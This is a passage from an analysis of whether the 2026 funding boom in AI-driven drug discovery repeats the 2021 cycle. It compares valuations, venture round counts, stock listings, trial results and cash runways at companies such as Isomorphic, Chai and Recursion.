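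Recursion's shares had fallen well below their listing price by spring 2022, three years before the company gave up on its drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain. This timing matters for judging the present boom because a fall in the market can cut off funding long before anyone knows whether the drugs work.

### Whether 2026 repeats it

The strongest similarity to 2021 is that valuations have risen ahead of results in patients. Investors then paid for Recursion's cell images and Exscientia's automated chemistry, hoping they would produce many drugs. Investors in Isomorphic and Chai are paying for better models with much the same hope. If the models make discovery cheaper without improving the success rate in trials, these valuations will be hard to justify.

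The sector also depends on the mood of technology investors, which can change quickly. When Isomorphic announced its Series C, Jensen wrote that technology shares were falling after a scandal at Nvidia had forced out its chief executive and American voters had backed restrictions on data centres. Isomorphic still raised $5 billion, but it had been negotiating for weeks and had Alphabet's backing. A smaller company that started fundraising that month might have had a much harder time.

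Investors have, however, been more selective than in 2021. BioCentury's *Biotech drew more venture dollars in 1H26 as deal count stayed lean* (2026) counted 366 biotech rounds of all kinds in the first half of 2026, compared with 663 in the first half of 2021. There were also far fewer stock market listings. Eluri's newsletter reported that biotech listings had raised $8.89 billion by early November, an average of $306.6 million each, which implies 29 listings, compared with 107 in 2021. BioPharma Dive reported at mid-year that most of the companies that had listed in 2026 were trading above their original price.

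Investors also have more evidence than they did in 2021. Zasocitinib has beaten a rival pill in a large trial, and drugs from Insilico and Generate have reached Phase 3. These results came mostly from companies that began long before the current boom, and they are little help in judging whether Isomorphic's or Chai's models are worth their current price. But they make it harder to argue that computer-designed molecules cannot succeed in patients.

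The biggest difference is how much cash the leading company holds. BenevolentAI and Recursion had to find more money or cut costs while their share prices were falling. On the spending estimates used earlier, Isomorphic could probably pay for its first trials for more than a decade from the Series B and C. Its valuation could collapse without forcing it to close or abandon its best projects, and Alphabet could add more money.

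Most of the other companies have no such protection. A business that raised the 2026 median of $48 million and spends $20 million a year will run out of money in about two and a half years, so many will need new investors in 2028 or 2029. Isomorphic's first cancer trial is unlikely to have full results before late 2028. If those results are late or poor, or technology investors have lost interest by then, the smaller companies could run short of money, as their predecessors did after 2021, even if their own drugs are promising.
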